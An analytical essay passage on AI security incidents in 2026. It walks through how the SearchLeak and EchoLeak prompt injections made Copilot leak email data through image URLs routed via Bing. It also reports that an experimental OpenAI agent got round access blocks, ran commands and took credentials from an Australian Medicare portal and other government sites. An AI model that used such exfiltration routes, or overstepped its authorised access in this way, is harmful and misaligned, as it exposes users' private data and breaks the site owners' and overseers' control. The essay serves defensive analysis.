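Almost exactly a year after the EchoLeak advisory, the security company Varonis described a similar attack on the same product in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attacker sends an employee a link to Copilot's search page with the search text already filled in. The link has a genuine microsoft.com address, so software that blocks suspicious links is unlikely to stop it. When the employee clicks, Copilot treats the text as a request and carries it out. In the demonstration, the request was to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image.

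Microsoft had a rule to prevent this too. Software wrapped each reply so that the browser would display any image code as plain text. But the browser displayed the reply as Copilot wrote it, and the software wrapped it only once it was complete. By then, the browser had already requested the image.

The list of approved sites excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. So the browser sent the request to Bing, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

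A leaked subject line can do harm because some services put login codes there. Varonis gives the example of an email whose subject contains a six-digit security code, which could help an attacker get into another account. Varonis says the same method could also reach meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans if the employee had access to them.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak differ more in their severity scores than in the data they put at risk, so the scores would be little help to a company deciding what its assistant should be able to read. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10. ThreatCluster, which collects security reports from other outlets, gives SearchLeak's score as 6.5 in Microsoft's advisory and 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft still rated SearchLeak critical under its own system, according to The Next Web.

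### What changed in a year

Both attacks sent data out in the address of an image, each through a different Microsoft service that the browser trusted. This was possible because the list approved sites by name, regardless of what they would do with an address. Varonis therefore advises companies to treat any approved site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible route for data to leave.

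A broader rule would stop the browser from loading any image whose address the model had written. Copilot could show fewer pictures, but an attacker could no longer use image requests to leak data through Teams, Bing or a similar service.

Other companies' products have had the same problem. When Aim Security published EchoLeak, Willison wrote that he had already seen attacks of this type, which leak private data through a link's URL, in a dozen products. He blamed the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the lethal trifecta.

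SearchLeak doesn't show whether Microsoft's classifier had improved. EchoLeak's instructions arrived in an email, which the classifier scanned as outside text, while SearchLeak's arrived through a link that put them where the employee's own request normally goes. Varonis doesn't mention having to get past a classifier. Over the year, Copilot may have become much harder to hijack by email but no harder to attack through a link.

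A request supplied through a link would also be a problem for some data-level designs. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request, so they would plan the attacker's task if they accepted the request from a link. Training a model to rank instructions by source would fail for the same reason. Checking who is allowed to read the data could still work, because the attacker isn't allowed to read the employee's mail. But the software would have to treat loading an image as sending a message, and recognise that Bing would pass the message on.

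A simpler measure would be to fill in the search text and wait for the employee to press Enter. This would give the employee a chance to notice the strange request, though someone who clicked the link without looking might also press Enter without looking.

Varonis had earlier used the same entry point in Reprompt, its attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The researchers were surprised that this entry point also worked on the business version, which was supposed to have extra guardrails.

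Leaving outside messages out of Copilot's context limits how an attack can get in, but not which of the company's own files a successful attack can reach. The ordinary file permissions held in both attacks, so an attacker could get only what the employee could open. However, a stranger can write to every employee almost as easily as to one. Suppose each employee who receives the attack has an independent 1% chance of leaking a particular file. If 300 people can open the file, the chance of a leak is

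1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

If only two directors can open the folder, the chance is about 2%. Correcting a folder's permissions would therefore have helped against EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but would not have fixed either flaw.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from an Australian government website while doing ordinary research. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to".

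IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives more of OpenAI's account. During internal training and evaluation, the company asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The exercise was meant to teach the model to find and analyse published statistics. OpenAI never intended to release the model and ran it without the full set of safeguards in its public products.

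The model gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for figures on Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands and wrote files on the server, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says its review has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

People disagreed at first about whether the agent had broken in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent "found a way around those blocks" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found evidence that the agent might not have needed to break in. The portal had no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also enabled guest access, and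 archived copies of the site's code show that the site automatically sent visitors to the guest entrance.

Martin wrote three days before OpenAI published its fuller account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI described to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, how the model made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface.

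Guest access explains why the agent needed no password, but not why the server ran the agent's commands, which goes well beyond letting a guest look up statistics. Martin also suggested that the files on the server might be charts the portal creates on request, but OpenAI's email describes a test file that the model created and then read back.

Access controls therefore failed on both sides. Services Australia's server accepted commands from a user without an account. OpenAI gave an experimental model access to live websites and had no control that stopped it from sending those commands. If Albanese's account is right, the model also tried to get around a refusal, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests.

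OpenAI didn't own the portal and couldn't correct its permissions. It could only train the model better, check its actions or restrict its connection to the internet. The usual argument for limiting access is therefore of little use to OpenAI here, because it depends on the company running the model also owning the data.

Even a list of approved websites might have failed, because the portal publishes the kind of statistics the task called for and could reasonably have been on the list. OpenAI could instead have given the model saved copies of public pages. The model could not then have attacked a live server, but it would have had less practice using real websites.

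### The other Australian sites

OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian government sites.

| Site | What the agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls and failed | Statistics that appear to have been public |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
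| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Made requests with credentials that the public tool supplies to browsers | Settings, job records, logs and website metadata |

The Institute's access controls protected its non-public data but didn't stop the agent from looking elsewhere. Information Age reports that the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the Institute.

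In the other two cases, the agents used a key or credentials that the sites had exposed or supplied, which is harder to call a break-in. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, initially described the activity on all three sites as entirely normal and limited to public information. The logs and settings listed in OpenAI's later statement make that description doubtful.

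Other agents behaved like the Australian ones. Martin reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had also probed two American sites in May and June. Their tasks were not about hacking, but they used standard attack methods, including SQL injection, while trying to retrieve ordinary data.

The Australian government and OpenAI chose different remedies after the Medicare incident. The minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer open-data platform. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had substantially increased the share of its computing power used to improve alignment, to a "low double-digit percentage". He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over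 rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Both remedies are reasonable because each side can change only part of the system. Better protection on the portal would also stop other developers' agents, including those run by criminals. If the model behaved better, it would cause less trouble on every badly protected site it visits, even when the site's owner doesn't know about the problem.

### Demonstrated flaws and stolen data

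No attacker is known to have stolen data in any of these incidents. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak maliciously, and ThreatCluster reports the same for SearchLeak. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. "Weaponized" is too strong, because researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before anyone is known to have used it. EchoLeak is still serious because it proved that a widely used product could leak data without the user clicking anything.

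In the Medicare case, OpenAI received non-public data it had no right to, but hadn't been trying to get the data. In the label failure, people received summaries of their own emails.

The attention an AI incident receives is a poor guide to how much harm it did. Ordinary data breaches have done far more visible damage than incidents involving AI agents. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists major Australian breaches since 2022, including those affecting 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus, 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank and 12.9 million people whose details the prescription service MediSecure held. It doesn't attribute any of them to an AI agent. That doesn't show agents are safe, because far fewer of them were running for most of that period.

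The absence of known thefts is also limited evidence that none occurred, because these attacks are hard to notice. Reddy and Gujral explain that an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. The Medicare timeline shows how long an intrusion can go unnoticed even when no attacker is trying to hide it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
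| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |

Services Australia learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI's email, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered otherwise. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed it.

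Early findings can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but eighteen days later it said the model had retrieved some. Anyone who classified the incident from the first notice would have underestimated its severity.

### Which protections failed

The next table sorts the four main incidents by type of protection.

| Protection | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Copilot label failure | Medicare portal |
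|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Failed | Failed | Not involved | Failed |
| Classifier on incoming text | Failed | Unknown | Not involved | Unknown |
| File or website permissions | Held | Held | Held | Failed |
| Fixed rules on what the model reads or sends | Failed | Failed | Failed | Unknown |

The model's judgement failed in all three incidents that depended on it. Fixed rules also failed in all three incidents where Microsoft had them. Each rule was supposed to stop exactly what happened, but failed because of a gap in its list, timing or code.

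Permissions have the best record. They held in three of the four incidents, and the Institute's controls held too. But in the EchoLeak and SearchLeak demonstrations, permissions only limited the attacker to what the employee could open, which might include the payroll in a company with many overshared folders.

Most of the fixes that the companies and the Australian government have described change the software around the model or the place where the data is stored. These choices are better evidence of what a company could do quickly than of what works best over time, because Microsoft can patch a server for every customer at once, while retraining a model takes longer and might not remove the particular behaviour. OpenAI's extra spending on alignment shows that a developer may also work on the model itself. The fixes therefore don't necessarily amount to an admission that better models aren't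 the answer, though someone who puts the data first could read them that way.

SearchLeak is evidence against blocking data leaks one route at a time. After EchoLeak, Microsoft closed the route that Aim Security had reported, but a year later another trusted service provided the same kind of route. This supports broader rules about what data may leave the system. It also gives some support to prioritizing protection of the model, because a model that ignored the email or refused the request in the link would have stopped the attack whichever service the attacker chose.

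### Attacks that leave no report

Four incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, and even a larger collection would leave out failed attacks, because incident reports describe the ones that succeeded. Nobody writes a report when a model ignores a planted instruction and the employee gets a normal summary, or when nothing leaks because the model had no access to the file the attacker wanted.

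Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails with hidden instructions to AI office assistants. The models ignore 950 and follow 50. In 30 of those 50 cases, the assistant can't open the file the attacker wants. In 15 of the remaining 20, a rule stops the file from leaving, so five attacks succeed.

| Protection | Attacks that reach it | Attacks it stops | Share it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
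| Limits on what the assistant reads | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Rules on where data goes | 20 | 15 | 75% |

An incident database would contain only the five successful attacks. In each, the model followed the attacker's instructions, and the assistant had access to the file and a way to send it out. Supporters of each approach could correctly say that their preferred protection was missing or failed in 100% of incidents, but none of them could tell from the database that the model had stopped 95% of the attacks.

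The full figures can mislead too. The model stops the most attacks partly because it comes first, and the other two protections can stop only the attacks it misses. A fair comparison would require sending the same attacks to the same assistant with one protection turned off at a time, an experiment that public incident reports never contain.

Researchers' choice of targets adds another bias. Three of the four incidents in the main table involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, which security companies have good reason to examine closely because it has millions of users and access to valuable data. A product that nobody examines may have worse flaws but no reported incidents, so the table doesn't show that Copilot is the least safe assistant.

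OpenAI's review of its own agents avoids part of this problem because the company searched its records instead of waiting for complaints. Information Age reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. By the time of the parliamentary hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

The review covers billions of training and evaluation runs. If two billion runs affected 100 organisations, the rate would be one organisation per 20 million runs. The true rate could be higher, because the review was unfinished and OpenAI was prioritising the most serious cases. The figure also combines very different tasks, most of which may have given the agent no reason to approach private data. But it shows how failures that are extremely rare per run can still affect many organisations. Few companies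 that use an office assistant could afford a search on this scale, and many may not keep the records it would require.

Breach surveys lack a comparison group. A survey might find that nearly all the companies with an AI-related breach lacked access controls for AI. To treat that as strong evidence that the controls work, we would also need to know how many companies without a breach lacked them.

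If 100 out of 1,000 companies had a breach and 95 of those 100 lacked access controls, the 95% figure alone would not show whether companies without access controls were breached more often. That also depends on how many of the other 900 lacked them.

| Unbreached companies without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (855 of 900) | 95 of 950, or 10% | 5 of 50, or 10% |
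| 50% (450 of 900) | 95 of 545, or 17% | 5 of 455, or 1% |

The controls make no difference in the top row, but in the bottom row companies without them are about 16 times as likely to have a breach. A survey that reports only the 95% figure doesn't show which case is true.

Even with a comparison group, the controls might not be the cause of a difference in breach rates. Companies that manage access to AI carefully probably also train their staff and install updates promptly. But they may detect more of their breaches, and so appear less safe than companies that don't look for them. A company that has just had a breach may also be more willing to admit that its controls were inadequate.

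An organization can only report a breach it knows about. In August 2026, Services Australia still did not know that an AI agent had got into its systems two months earlier.
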